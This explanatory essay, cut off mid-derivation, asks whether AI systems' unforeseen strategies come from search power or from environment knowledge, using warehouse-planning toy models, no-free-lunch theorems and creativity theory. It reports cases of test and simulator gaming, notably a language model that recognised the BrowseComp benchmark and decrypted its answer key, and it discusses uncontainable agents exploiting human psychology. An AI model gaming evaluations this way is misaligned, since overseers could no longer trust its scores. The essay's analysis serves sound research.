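# Search power versus world understanding as the source of unanticipated strategies

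## What it means for a strategy to come from search or from understanding

Artificial systems often succeed at tasks in ways their designers did not foresee. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describes how Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to breed simulated creatures that jump. Some of them shot into the air by knocking two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the simulator's collision code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in 2026 the language model identified the benchmark BrowseComp as the source of its research questions, found the encryption method and key in public code, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers.

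A system may arrive at an unanticipated strategy in two ways. It may search harder, trying more options against a fixed model of its environment or without any model. Or it may have a richer model that includes actions and effects the designers overlooked. Which of these matters more affects how to forecast such strategies, because they might increase with computation or with what the system has learned about its environment.

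Sims's creatures look like a product of search and Claude's decryption like a product of understanding, but the Claude case is mixed. A critic at flyingpenguin, in *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, stresses that the key was there for anyone to find. The post also cites Anthropic's account that the model used more than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on ordinary research before it suspected a test, which is a lot of search.

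### The terms

Search power is how many candidate strategies a system generates and tests, and how strongly it selects among them. The search space is the set of candidates the search can express, and running the search longer does not enlarge it. An evaluator, such as a reward, a fitness function, a test suite or a human grader, scores each candidate. An environment model is anything in the system that predicts the effects of its actions, whether it is explicit or stored in the learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

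An affordance is something an environment allows an agent to do. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word in 1977, and the standard illustration is that water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, give it a mathematical form. Write $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the probabilities of the next state when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $I_a(s)$ for the "intent", the probabilities that the action is supposed to produce. The pair $(s,a)$ belongs to the affordance when

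$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. On a grid of cells, "move left" works everywhere except in the cells against the left wall.

Because the formula uses the true $P$, an affordance exists whether or not anybody has noticed it. But the formula presupposes an intent, and nobody would have listed "rise into the air" as the intended result of a creature bumping its own limbs together. The wider, informal sense of "affordance" includes such possibilities.

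An unanticipated strategy is one that scores well and that a specified observer, usually the designer, did not foresee. This differs from specification gaming, which is scoring well in a way the evaluator's designer did not intend. Designers can foresee an exploit and fail to prevent it, and they can welcome a strategy they did not foresee. Scores are a poor guide to whether either has occurred. Anthropic lists 11 "unintended solutions" in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp in the change log of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and re-ran those problems, the system still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

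### Surprise needs an observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they treat it as part of the experimenter's "subjective experience". They also warn that, because of hindsight bias, readers who have seen an exploit explained overestimate how easily they would have predicted it.

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère built a test on the same idea. A designer describes a system in terms of local rules. An observer who knows those rules describes the behaviour of the whole, and that behaviour counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. Simulated flocking passed easily in 1987. Each bird followed three rules (avoid crowding your neighbours, match their heading, stay near their average position), and the flock parted around obstacles and closed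 up again. Ronald and colleagues suggested that flocking might no longer pass after the technique became widespread in computer graphics, even though the three rules had not changed.

They also disagreed with the roboticist Luc Steels, who called a robot's wall-following behaviour emergent. They thought anyone who knew its two component behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, could readily deduce the result.

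So the same behaviour can be an unanticipated strategy to one designer and expected by another who has read the right bug reports. A study that compares how often two systems surprise people has to use the same observers for both, or it may be measuring differences between the observers. The word "unexpected" often appears without any mention of who was surprised. For example, OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, applies it to the BrowseComp case in an AI-generated summary that does not identify whose expectations failed.

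Surprise also comes in degrees. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to pick up litter. The engineer expects the robot to work but cannot explain how it does so in terms of its sensors and motors. They call this "unsurprising surprise" and distinguish it from surprise that takes an observer utterly aback. Neither kind shows that the machine originated anything. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretension to originate anything. In 1950, Alan Turing recast her point as a question about whether machines could surprise him. *What got lost in translation*, from the University of Birmingham, describes this substitution as peculiar.

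### How four kinds of system arrive at a strategy

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a data structure. It scores every design with a fitness function, copies the high scorers, randomly changes the copies and scores them again, usually for many generations. The search is blind because nothing in this loop predicts which change will help. The designer's knowledge goes into the encoding and the fitness function, and anything the process accumulates is stored in the surviving designs. No part of Sims's algorithm had to represent the collision bug, because a creature that happened to trigger it scored well and left more offspring.

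Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts the behaviour of a single agent. The agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each action a probability in each state), receives a reward, and shifts the policy toward actions that led to high reward. Some randomness in its choices leads it to try new actions. What it learns is stored in the policy's weights or in a value function, which estimates the long-run reward to expect from a state. The agent has no explicit model of the environment to plan with. However, "model-free" describes the learning rule, and a trained network may still hold predictive information that nobody deliberately put there.

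Trial and error of this sort can reveal affordances. In *Rediscovering Affordance*, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2021) built a virtual robot that learned from success and failure which movements suited which interactive controls. The robot adapted much as people do but more slowly, which the researchers take as a sign that people have additional mechanisms.

Planning means comparing possible action sequences by predicting their results before acting. The planner needs an environment model with two parts, the reward $r(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A standard method, value iteration, works out the worth $V$ of every state by applying this update until the numbers settle:

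$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner then takes the action with the highest predicted total. If $r$ and $P$ are unknown, the system can estimate them from data and plan with the estimates, an approach that Khetarpal and colleagues analyse. A planner's knowledge is in the environment model and its search is in the update, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. This is much harder with the other three kinds of system.

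A language-model agent begins with a network already trained on a huge body of text. The network reads the task and writes a next step, such as a web query or a piece of code. A tool carries out the step, and the result is added to the text the network reads before it writes again. The agent may try few candidates compared with an evolutionary search, but they are far from random, because the training text makes some steps much more likely than others. The agent tests some ideas by running them with tools, where a command may fail, and others in written reasoning, where it may drop an idea before acting on it. Its knowledge is held in the network's weights, the text accumulated during the task, and any files and websites the tools can reach.

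The BrowseComp episode involved both search and understanding. The agent needed prior knowledge to identify the benchmark. Claude's web tool could not process the encrypted file's format, so the agent searched for another copy and found one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.

### Testing the thing or testing a prediction

Where a system tests candidates is a separate question from how many it tests. Writers on optimisation distinguish search in the territory, which means testing real things, from search in a map, which means testing predictions about them. Their toy example is finding the rock in a pile that is closest in mass to a reference weight without going over.

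Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest rock that is no heavier than a given reference. They can search the territory by picking up the rocks one at a time and using a balance. They discard any rock heavier than the reference, compare each remaining rock with the best so far, and keep the heavier of the two. They can also search a map by first weighing every rock on a scale and entering the masses in a spreadsheet, then running the same algorithm on the numbers and fetching the rock it selects.

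Building the map takes work, but it serves many purposes. Suppose the pile holds 1,000 rocks and the only tool is a balance. Searching the territory takes up to 2,000 comparisons for each new reference weight. Sorting the rocks once takes about 10,000 comparisons, after which each new reference weight needs only about 10. In the worst case, sorting takes fewer comparisons overall by the sixth question. Building a map also makes sense before anyone knows what the question will be. However, it relies on the extra assumptions that the scale stays calibrated, the spreadsheet has no errors, and nobody mixes up the rocks. A list of masses also doesn't help if someone later wants the most beautiful rock.

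Critics doubt that the line between search and understanding is sharp, and it may be a matter of degree. A map is a physical object, so the difference may only be where the information is stored. Many real searches also alternate between the two. For example, a person looking for a stall in a park checks the phone, looks around, then checks the phone again.

The objection is strongest for simulators. A physics simulator is a map for an engineer who plans to build the robot, but it is the territory for an evolutionary algorithm that runs and is scored entirely inside it. To resolve this, we must first decide what counts as the environment, and the natural choice is wherever the evaluator scores strategies. By that convention, Sims's algorithm and model-free learning search the territory, a planner searches a map, and a language-model agent does some of both.

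### Sutton, Lenat and Feigenbaum, and Yudkowsky

Debates about search and knowledge in AI often draw on the same few texts, though none was written to answer exactly where unforeseen strategies come from.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation are ultimately the most effective. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods built on human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation.

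"The Bitter Lesson" argues against relying on knowledge that researchers build in, though people sometimes misread it as favoring search over understanding. A value function that a Go program learns for itself is also knowledge, and Sutton counts it among the reasons for success. He wants "agents that can discover like we can". His evidence also concerns performance. Deep search beat Kasparov, but Sutton does not say whether the winning moves surprised the people who wrote the program.

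*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) makes the classic case for knowledge. Its Knowledge Principle is that a system performs at a high level primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. Lenat and Feigenbaum support this with Dendral, a program that worked out chemical structures from spectral data. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, topology alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules of valence cut these to 14,715,814, heuristics for mass spectra to 1,284,792, first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data to 1.

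In that example, every structure was in the search space from the start, and knowledge of chemistry ruled out all but one. Such knowledge makes a search faster without adding any options to it, and they mention a machine with 43 million processors as the alternative. They also acknowledge the common view of knowledge as "Compiled Search", and they concede what later became Sutton's best case, that a big enough speed-up "really could solve the problem" for a fixed target such as beating all humans at chess.

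Two other parts of the paper bear more directly on unforeseen strategies. The Breadth Hypothesis says that in novel situations a problem solver often has to fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies from distant fields. The paper also argues that programs should be able to surprise their builders, since an experiment that cannot do so teaches nothing. Lenat's program AM applied a few hundred mathematical heuristics to 100 starting concepts, with no target result, and produced hundreds of surprises. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Computing time had been expected to be the limit, but the paper reports that the real limit was how little the program knew about the world. However, this is a builder's account of his own programs, and it includes no trial that varied the knowledge while holding the computation fixed.

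*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) comes nearest to the question because it is about prediction. An agent is cognitively uncontainable to us in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game, but its behavior outside the game is fully containable because the novice knows it won't physically move or knock over the pieces.

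In the strong form of the idea, a strategy relies on facts the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. That person might well think of cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution without knowing the physics that makes it work. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion page, adds that even someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to cool anything. It argues that more surprising exploits of human psychology are likely, because psychology is complicated and has a record of them, but that chemistry is so well understood that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

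The air conditioner example shows that knowledge an observer lacks can produce a strategy the observer would not foresee, but it does not show that an air conditioner can only come from knowledge. As Yudkowsky specifies, the example works only as long as nobody switches the machine on. A search that tested real machines with a thermometer would keep a working air conditioner that nobody understood, provided it ever generated one. How likely that is depends on the size of the search space and on whether a half-finished air conditioner cools the room at all. Yudkowsky also allows that a system less competent than a person can be unpredictable if it searches a region that people handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

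## What search can reach with a fixed model, and what a richer model adds

The chance that a blind search ever generates something like Yudkowsky's air conditioner is hard to estimate, but the same kind of chance is easy to calculate in a small invented planning problem.

### Ten actions and a hatch

A warehouse robot has to move a parcel from one room to the next. Its environment model lists ten actions, such as driving to the east door or pushing the parcel forward, and predicts what each one does. There are $10^6$ possible six-action plans. Suppose exactly one of them works, a long route through the loading bay. A planner that checks every plan is certain to find it, and one that checks them in random order needs about 500,000 checks on average.

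The wall between the rooms also has a hatch that the robot could open, but the engineer left it out of the model. Once the model includes "open the hatch" as an eleventh action, the robot needs only two steps, opening the hatch and pushing the parcel through. Eleven actions give only $11^2 = 121$ two-step plans, so a planner that starts with short plans finds this one almost immediately. A planner with only the original ten actions never finds it, however long it runs, because every plan it generates is made up of those ten actions.

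The extra action also raises the number of six-step plans to $11^6 = 1{,}771{,}561$. When the parcel is too big for the hatch, the robot still needs the loading-bay route, and searching for it takes 77% longer with the richer model.

Knowledge can also shrink a search. If the robot knows that only three of the ten original actions matter for this job, it has $3^6 = 729$ six-step plans to check instead of a million. The working plan was already among the million, so the knowledge only helps the robot find it sooner. Dendral's rules of chemistry worked the same way.

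Knowing about the hatch lets the planner express a strategy it otherwise couldn't, while knowing which three actions matter makes it likely to try a strategy it could already express. The philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar distinction about human creativity in *Precis of The creative mind* (1994), between "improbabilist" creativity, which combines familiar ideas in new ways, and "impossibilist" creativity, which produces ideas that could not have arisen within the earlier way of thinking.

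Either job can lead to a strategy that the engineer did not foresee. An engineer who has overlooked the hatch will not predict a plan that uses it, and nobody reads through a million plans to see which one works. But neither job guarantees a surprise. An engineer who adds the hatch to the model by hand will expect the robot to use it. The plan is a surprise when the robot has learned about the hatch without the engineer knowing.

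A model can also list an action but leave out one of its effects. Suppose one of the ten actions switches on a fan, and the fan happens to blow the hatch open. "Fan, then push" is among the 100 two-step plans, but the planner rejects it only because the model predicts the wrong result. A robot that physically tried all the two-step plans would find that this one works within 100 attempts.

### When the new action is a chain of smaller moves

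Suppose opening the hatch takes the robot a chain of eight motor moves with ten options each, and only one chain works. A blind search that acts in the world and picks every move at random then opens the hatch with probability $10^{-8}$ per try. (This leaves out the push, which lowers the probability by another factor of ten if the robot picks it at random too.) After 100 million tries the chance of at least one success is about 63%, and after 300 million it is about 95%. At one try per second, 100 million tries take a little over three years. A simulator that runs 10,000 tries per second finishes them in under three hours.

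At the level of motor moves, then, the search space already included using the hatch. Knowing about the hatch turns that strategy from a possible but very improbable one into one of 121 short plans. At this level, making a strategy expressible is therefore an extreme case of making it likely.

This works only for a search over motor moves. A planner that strings together the ten listed actions cannot find the hatch, and a robot without an arm cannot open it, however its actions are described. Anyone who claims that search "could have found" a strategy needs to specify the basic moves, because the truth of the claim can depend on them.

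The figure of $10^{-8}$ also applies only if seven correct moves out of eight earn nothing. Suppose instead that the hatch visibly loosens with each correct move and the evaluator gives credit for that. The search can then settle the first move within ten tries, then the second, and so on, for at most 80 tries in total instead of around 100 million, with no change to the robot's knowledge or basic moves. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) explains that biologists face the same problem with wings, because a single set of simultaneous mutations has practically no chance of producing one. The usual answer is that the intermediate structures were useful for something else, such as a half-wing that trapped insects.

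### Boden and Wiggins on changing the space

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden describes a style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, as a "conceptual space" with rules that generate everything in it. Exploratory creativity finds what is in the space. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, so that ideas can arise that could not have arisen before. Her standard example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to change the assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms to propose that benzene was a ring.

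In the warehouse, finding the loading-bay route is exploration and adding the hatch is transformation. But Boden concedes there is no clear boundary between the two. Any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make Boden's account precise in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). He starts with a universe $U$ of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ picks out the conceptual space $C$ from $U$, a second set $T$ governs how a particular creator searches, and a third set $E$ evaluates what the creator finds. Wiggins argues that Boden had combined $R$ and $T$. When they are separated, a concept can be in $C$ but unreachable because $T$ never leads to it. For example, a warehouse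 planner that gives up after five steps will never try the loading-bay route, even though its ten actions can express it.

The two failures need different fixes. Wiggins calls it "conceptual uninspiration" when the space contains nothing of value, and the fix within the system is to change $R$ or $E$. He calls it "generative uninspiration" when the creator's technique misses the valuable things in the space, and the usual fix is to change $T$. The planner that gives up too early needs only a longer search, while a planner whose parcel can leave the room only through the hatch needs another action.

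Wiggins adds that these events probably often look the same from the outside. This is a serious difficulty for case reports of surprising behaviour, because someone who sees only the finished strategy may be unable to tell whether the system gained new options or reached one it had always had.

He then argues that transformation is itself a kind of exploration. The rules $R$ and $T$ are written in some language, so a program can search through possible rules as it does through plans. It keeps a new set of rules if they lead to a valued concept that the old rules did not. In the warehouse, the search through rules looks for an eleventh action. There are $10^8$ candidate chains of eight motor moves, and each one adds 21 two-step plans to the original 100, so in the worst case the program has to check 2.1 billion plans to find the hatch. A planner whose model already includes the hatch has at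 most 121 plans to check.

Boden replied that exploration changes none of the initial rules of the search space, whereas transformation changes some. She cites genetic algorithms, a family of evolutionary algorithms, as metarules that change other rules but stay the same themselves. She therefore accepts that a fixed procedure can transform a space, and objects only to the conclusion that there is no real distinction between exploration and transformation. She and Wiggins would agree on every count in the warehouse example. Wiggins argues that a search can transform the space, and Boden adds that this search ranges over different objects than exploration does.

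Wiggins and Boden differ more sharply on whether a blind process can be transformationally creative. Wiggins thinks true transformational creativity requires a creator that is in some sense aware of the rules it applies, and he classes happy accidents separately, as "serendipitous" creativity. Boden's best candidates for transformation in AI are evolutionary programs, which have no such awareness. For unanticipated strategies, this is a dispute about labels, because a robot that gets through the hatch by fumbling surprises the engineer as much as one that reasoned about it.

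Boden's examples from computer art also suggest that a program can surprise its maker without a radical change of rules. Karl Sims, who bred the jumping creatures, wrote a graphics program in which mutations could nest one whole image-generating program inside another. It often produced images that bore no resemblance to their predecessors. The sculptor William Latham allowed only minor changes, such as a new value for a numerical parameter. His images stayed within his own style, yet he said he could not have imagined them himself. Boden reports these as single cases and does not count how often either program surprised its maker.

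Boden also describes a dispute about the limits of search. Some critics argued that no program could evolve a fundamentally new sense organ, because the programmer decides in advance which physical quantities the program can respond to. Boden allows that this may be true of pure simulations. But a search that acts in the physical world can use physical effects that no one specified in advance. When a team at the University of Sussex was evolving circuits in hardware, one circuit became a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor.

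### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems can look like a proof that knowledge has to do all the work. They show something narrower. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm looks at the candidates and scores it has seen so far and picks a new candidate, never the same one twice. After $m$ picks it has a list of scores, $d_m$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, the theorem is

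$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Across every possible problem, all algorithms produce any given list of scores equally often. An algorithm that tries to climb towards high scores therefore does no better on average than one that tries to descend.

The theorem holds exactly in the warehouse if one six-step plan works and is equally likely to be any of the million. Every order of checking then takes about 500,000 checks on average. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems if and only if each problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. Closed under permutation means that shuffling the scores among the candidates gives another problem in the set. The warehouse problems meet this condition when the working plan can be any of the million,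 but not when it must use only these three actions, because a shuffle can move it outside the 729 plans that do. In that case, a planner that checks those 729 first needs 365 checks on average, and one that leaves them until last needs 999,636.

Igel and Toussaint also conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. So the theorems do not show that all search methods are equally good in the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not an argument that all problems are equally likely. He treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other things.

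The most useful of these other things is a formula for how well an algorithm does when some problems are more likely than others:

$$P(d_m \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a)\, P(f).$$

Performance depends on how well the first factor, which describes the algorithm, lines up with the second, which describes the world. Wolpert and Macready call this alignment. They stress that a problem's structure gives no formal reason to expect an algorithm to do well unless somebody knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm. Suppose the working plan uses at most three different actions. A robot that does not know this has a million plans to search. If it knows that some three actions are enough, but not which three, it has 67,600. If it also knows which three, it has 729. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready sum up the lesson as the need to exploit problem-specific knowledge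 to do better than random.

Researchers still disagree about how much weight the uniform case deserves. Wolpert and Macready argue that it is not an anomaly, because the same equality holds when they average over all possible distributions of problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) criticises Wolpert's version of this argument for the parallel theorems about learning from data, and says he needs to justify the assumption of uniformity. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes the related point that the distribution of real search problems is not drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. This seems right, though it does not change the formula for alignment.

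Search power still helps. The theorem compares algorithms after the same number of evaluations, and even a random search does better with more evaluations. A planner that checks 900,000 of the million plans has a 90% chance of finding the one that works.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't cover adding the hatch, which changes that set. It bears on whether a search tries an expressible strategy early, but doesn't explain how strategies become expressible.

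Wolpert and Macready's way of counting also doesn't separate internal search from knowledge. They count only calls to the evaluator and leave out measures such as running time. If a robot searches a billion plans inside its environment model and then tries one in the warehouse, the theorem counts this as a single evaluation by a well-aligned algorithm, the same as if the robot had known which plan to try without searching.

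### Campbell's argument that knowledge comes from earlier search

If alignment does so much, it is natural to ask where it comes from. Wolpert's own example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. He supposes that many thousands of person-years of research have produced algorithms that suit the versions of the problem researchers care about. The psychologist Donald Campbell had a more general answer, which he proposed in 1960 and called blind variation and selective retention. Spelled out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

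1. Nobody can use knowledge they do not yet have. Where people go beyond what they know, they make their trials without foresight, and in that sense blindly.
2. When trials are not blind, knowledge retained from the past is guiding them. It screens out bad candidates before the environment gets the chance to.
3. That guiding knowledge fits the world, and the fit needs an explanation. The explanation is that it came from earlier trials, of which people (or their ancestors) kept the successes.
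4. This cannot go back forever, so the chain must end in trials with no knowledge behind them.

It follows that all knowledge descends from blind search. The book *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell calling this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". The engineer in the warehouse knows about hatches because somebody taught the engineer, and that knowledge goes back to a person fiddling with a latch.

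The first step may be true merely by definition. If "new" knowledge means whatever existing knowledge could not have predicted, people must find it blindly. *Without Miracles* accepts that one can state the theory as a tautology, but denies that one has to or that this makes the theory false. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the controversy has lasted for half a century because neither side defined its terms. He describes each idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness, and people's prior knowledge of that usefulness, so blindness comes in degrees. The fumbling robot's successful chain of moves has a probability of $10^{-8}$, is very useful, and comes with no prior knowledge. For the robot that knows about the hatch, the usefulness is the same and the other two values are much higher.

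Critics of the second and third steps point out that scientists do not guess at random. An astronomer's conjectures, for example, are usually about astronomy. One of Stein and Lipton's two answers is that much of the randomness is hidden. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a con man tells half of a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After a few rounds, the remaining gamblers think he can see the future. Similarly, an engineer who sees only the attempt that opened the hatch might conclude that the robot understood latches.

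Stein and Lipton do not think hidden randomness is enough to explain discoveries like Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They also argue that heuristics guide scientists' guesses, and that most of these heuristics survive from earlier, mostly blind variation. They allow that some may be innate.

The third step is the weakest. The definition of guided trials does not establish it, and *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which defends Campbell's view, openly calls this step a postulate. *Variations in Variation and Selection* also places the selection account of science among the cases with less consensus. One can believe that evolution produced eyes and brains by blind variation and still doubt that scientific theories grow the same way.

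### Does the origin of knowledge matter now?

Even if Campbell is right about all of it, the history of knowledge does not settle how much an extra unit of knowledge adds today. Another million checks over its ten actions would bring the warehouse robot no closer to the hatch, but adding the eleventh action gives it 21 more two-step plans, one of which works. Learning about latches may once have taken somebody 100 million tries, but the robot does not have to repeat them.

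The reply is stronger when the earlier search had a different purpose. People may have learned to open hatches to let in air, much as half-wings trapped insects before wings were used for flight. Even if all knowledge came from search, the search that taught people to open hatches used a different evaluator from the robot's, so extending the robot's present search would not repeat it.

But the reply fails when learning and planning share one computing budget. Suppose the warehouse owner can use computing time either to plan each delivery or to let the robot fumble with the hatch until it opens. Assume also that a real try takes as much of the budget as a check in the model, which favors fumbling. The robot needs about $10^8$ tries to learn to open the hatch, but it only has to learn once. Each delivery then takes at most 121 checks, compared with up to a million for the long route. If the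 long route takes the full million each time, learning to open the hatch uses less of the budget overall from the 101st delivery onwards. The origin of the knowledge matters a great deal here because it determines how much of the budget is needed to acquire it.

So the reply works for a system that already has its knowledge. If a system has to do its own learning, learning and search draw on the same resource, and Campbell's history counts toward the total used. Two people could disagree about whether search or understanding produced the hatch plan simply because one counts the training and the other does not.

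### Why "mainly" may have no single answer

Even for a system whose knowledge is already in place, the extra units may not have separate effects. Imagine a test with four versions of a system, all working on the same tasks. Beforehand, one panel of engineers writes down every strategy it expects. Afterwards, the experimenter counts the high-scoring strategies that were not on the panel's list. The numbers are invented:

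| Unanticipated strategies | Original model | Richer model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary search** | 1 | 2 |
| **More search** | 3 | 12 |

Both improvements together raise the count from 1 to 12, a gain of 11. More search alone adds 2 and the richer model alone adds 1. The other 8, which statisticians call the interaction, appear only when the system has both.

Whether search or the richer model gets credit for those 8 depends on which one the experimenter adds first. If search is added first, it gets 2 and the richer model gets the remaining 9. If the richer model is added first, it gets 1 and search gets 10. People can therefore accurately cite this table to argue either that understanding matters most or that search does.

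The Shapley value, a method from game theory, forces an answer by averaging over the two orders. It gives search 6 and the model 5, but it does this by splitting the interaction evenly, so each side would get 4 of the 8 whatever had caused them. The interaction seems much smaller when measured as a ratio. More search triples the count and the richer model doubles it, so we might expect both together to multiply it by 6. They multiply it by 12, which makes the interaction a factor of two rather than 8 out of 11.

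The warehouse shows how such an interaction can arise. One planner can check 20 two-step plans, and another can check 121. If their model leaves out the hatch, neither ever finds the hatch plan. If the model includes the hatch, the first planner finds the plan about 17% of the time when it checks in random order, and the second always finds it. Adding both the hatch and the extra search therefore raises the success rate by 100 percentage points. The hatch alone adds about 17 points and the extra search alone adds none, so the other 83 come from the interaction.

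The answer also depends on where the system starts. When looking for short plans, a planner that knows about the hatch and can already run 121 checks gains nothing from more search, while one that can run only 20 gains with every extra check. The two improvements also have no common unit, so which one helps more could change if the increase in search were ten times as large or the richer model had one fewer action.

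Sometimes one factor is the main cause. Suppose the four counts were 1 with neither change, 9 with more search, 2 with a richer model and 11 with both. Search would then account for 8 of the 10 extra strategies if it were added first and 9 if it were added second, so it would be fair to call it the main cause. Showing this requires all four counts, and a study that varies only the search or only the model has just two.

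## Searching harder with an inaccurate model

The warehouse robot's planner missed plans that would have worked because its environment model lacked information about the hatch and the fan. An environment model can also wrongly predict that a useless plan will succeed. That error does more damage, because a planner selects the plans predicted to do best.

### A longer search can pick a worse plan

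Suppose the robot has five delivery routes, each with a true value out of 100. The environment model predicts these values with some error, and the planner checks the routes in this invented table from top to bottom.

| Route | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side door | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Loading bay | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Main corridor | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Between the racks | 40 | 58 | +18 |
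| Over the conveyor belt | 10 | 85 | +75 |

A planner with time for one check takes the side door and gets 50. With two checks it gets 60, and with three it gets 70. A fourth check doesn't change the result. With a fifth, the planner finds the conveyor belt, which it rates highly because its environment model has no data on wheels on a moving belt, and the robot drives onto the belt and gets 10.

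In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) use the term "planner overfitting" for when search optimises parts of an agent's behaviour to exploit errors in its environment model. They compare it to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a very flexible learner fits the quirks of a small data set and then does badly on new data.

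Searching more plans can help even when the planner's predictions are inaccurate. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the prediction errors are independent of those values and follow a bell curve of the same width. If the planner picks the best-looking of 10 plans, that plan is predicted to beat the average by about 22 points but actually beats it by about 11. With 1,000 plans, the predicted gain is about 46 points and the actual gain is about 23. The actual gain is half the predicted gain in both cases, but it still grows as the planner searches more plans.

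The trouble starts when a few errors are much larger than the differences between plans. Suppose the environment model is exactly right about most plans, whose values spread evenly from 0 to 90, but one plan in 1,000 is a phantom, with a prediction of 100 and a true value of 0. A planner that checks plans at random then does as follows:

| Plans checked | Chance of meeting a phantom | Average true value of the chosen plan |
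|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 81 |
| 30 | 3% | 85 |
| 100 | 10% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1 |

The planner here does best when it checks about 30 plans. If a more accurate environment model has only one phantom in 100,000 plans, the best number rises to about 300, and a planner that checks 1,000 still averages 89.

In a well-known early case, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller entirely inside the simulation. Some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these movements did not work in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation harder to exploit by adding randomness to it.

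### Why scarce data favours a short horizon

A planner can search harder by checking more plans or by looking further ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when an agent estimates its environment model from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy.

They measured the damage as a planning loss. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the true environment, and let $\hat\pi_\gamma$ be the policy that looks best in the estimated environment model to a planner with discount $\gamma$. The planning loss is

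$$L(\gamma) = \max_s \Big( V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi_\gamma}(s) \Big).$$

Both values $V$ come from running the policies in the true environment with the task's own discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. A planner with discount $\gamma$ plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The best horizon is the one that minimizes the loss.

Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on this loss, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

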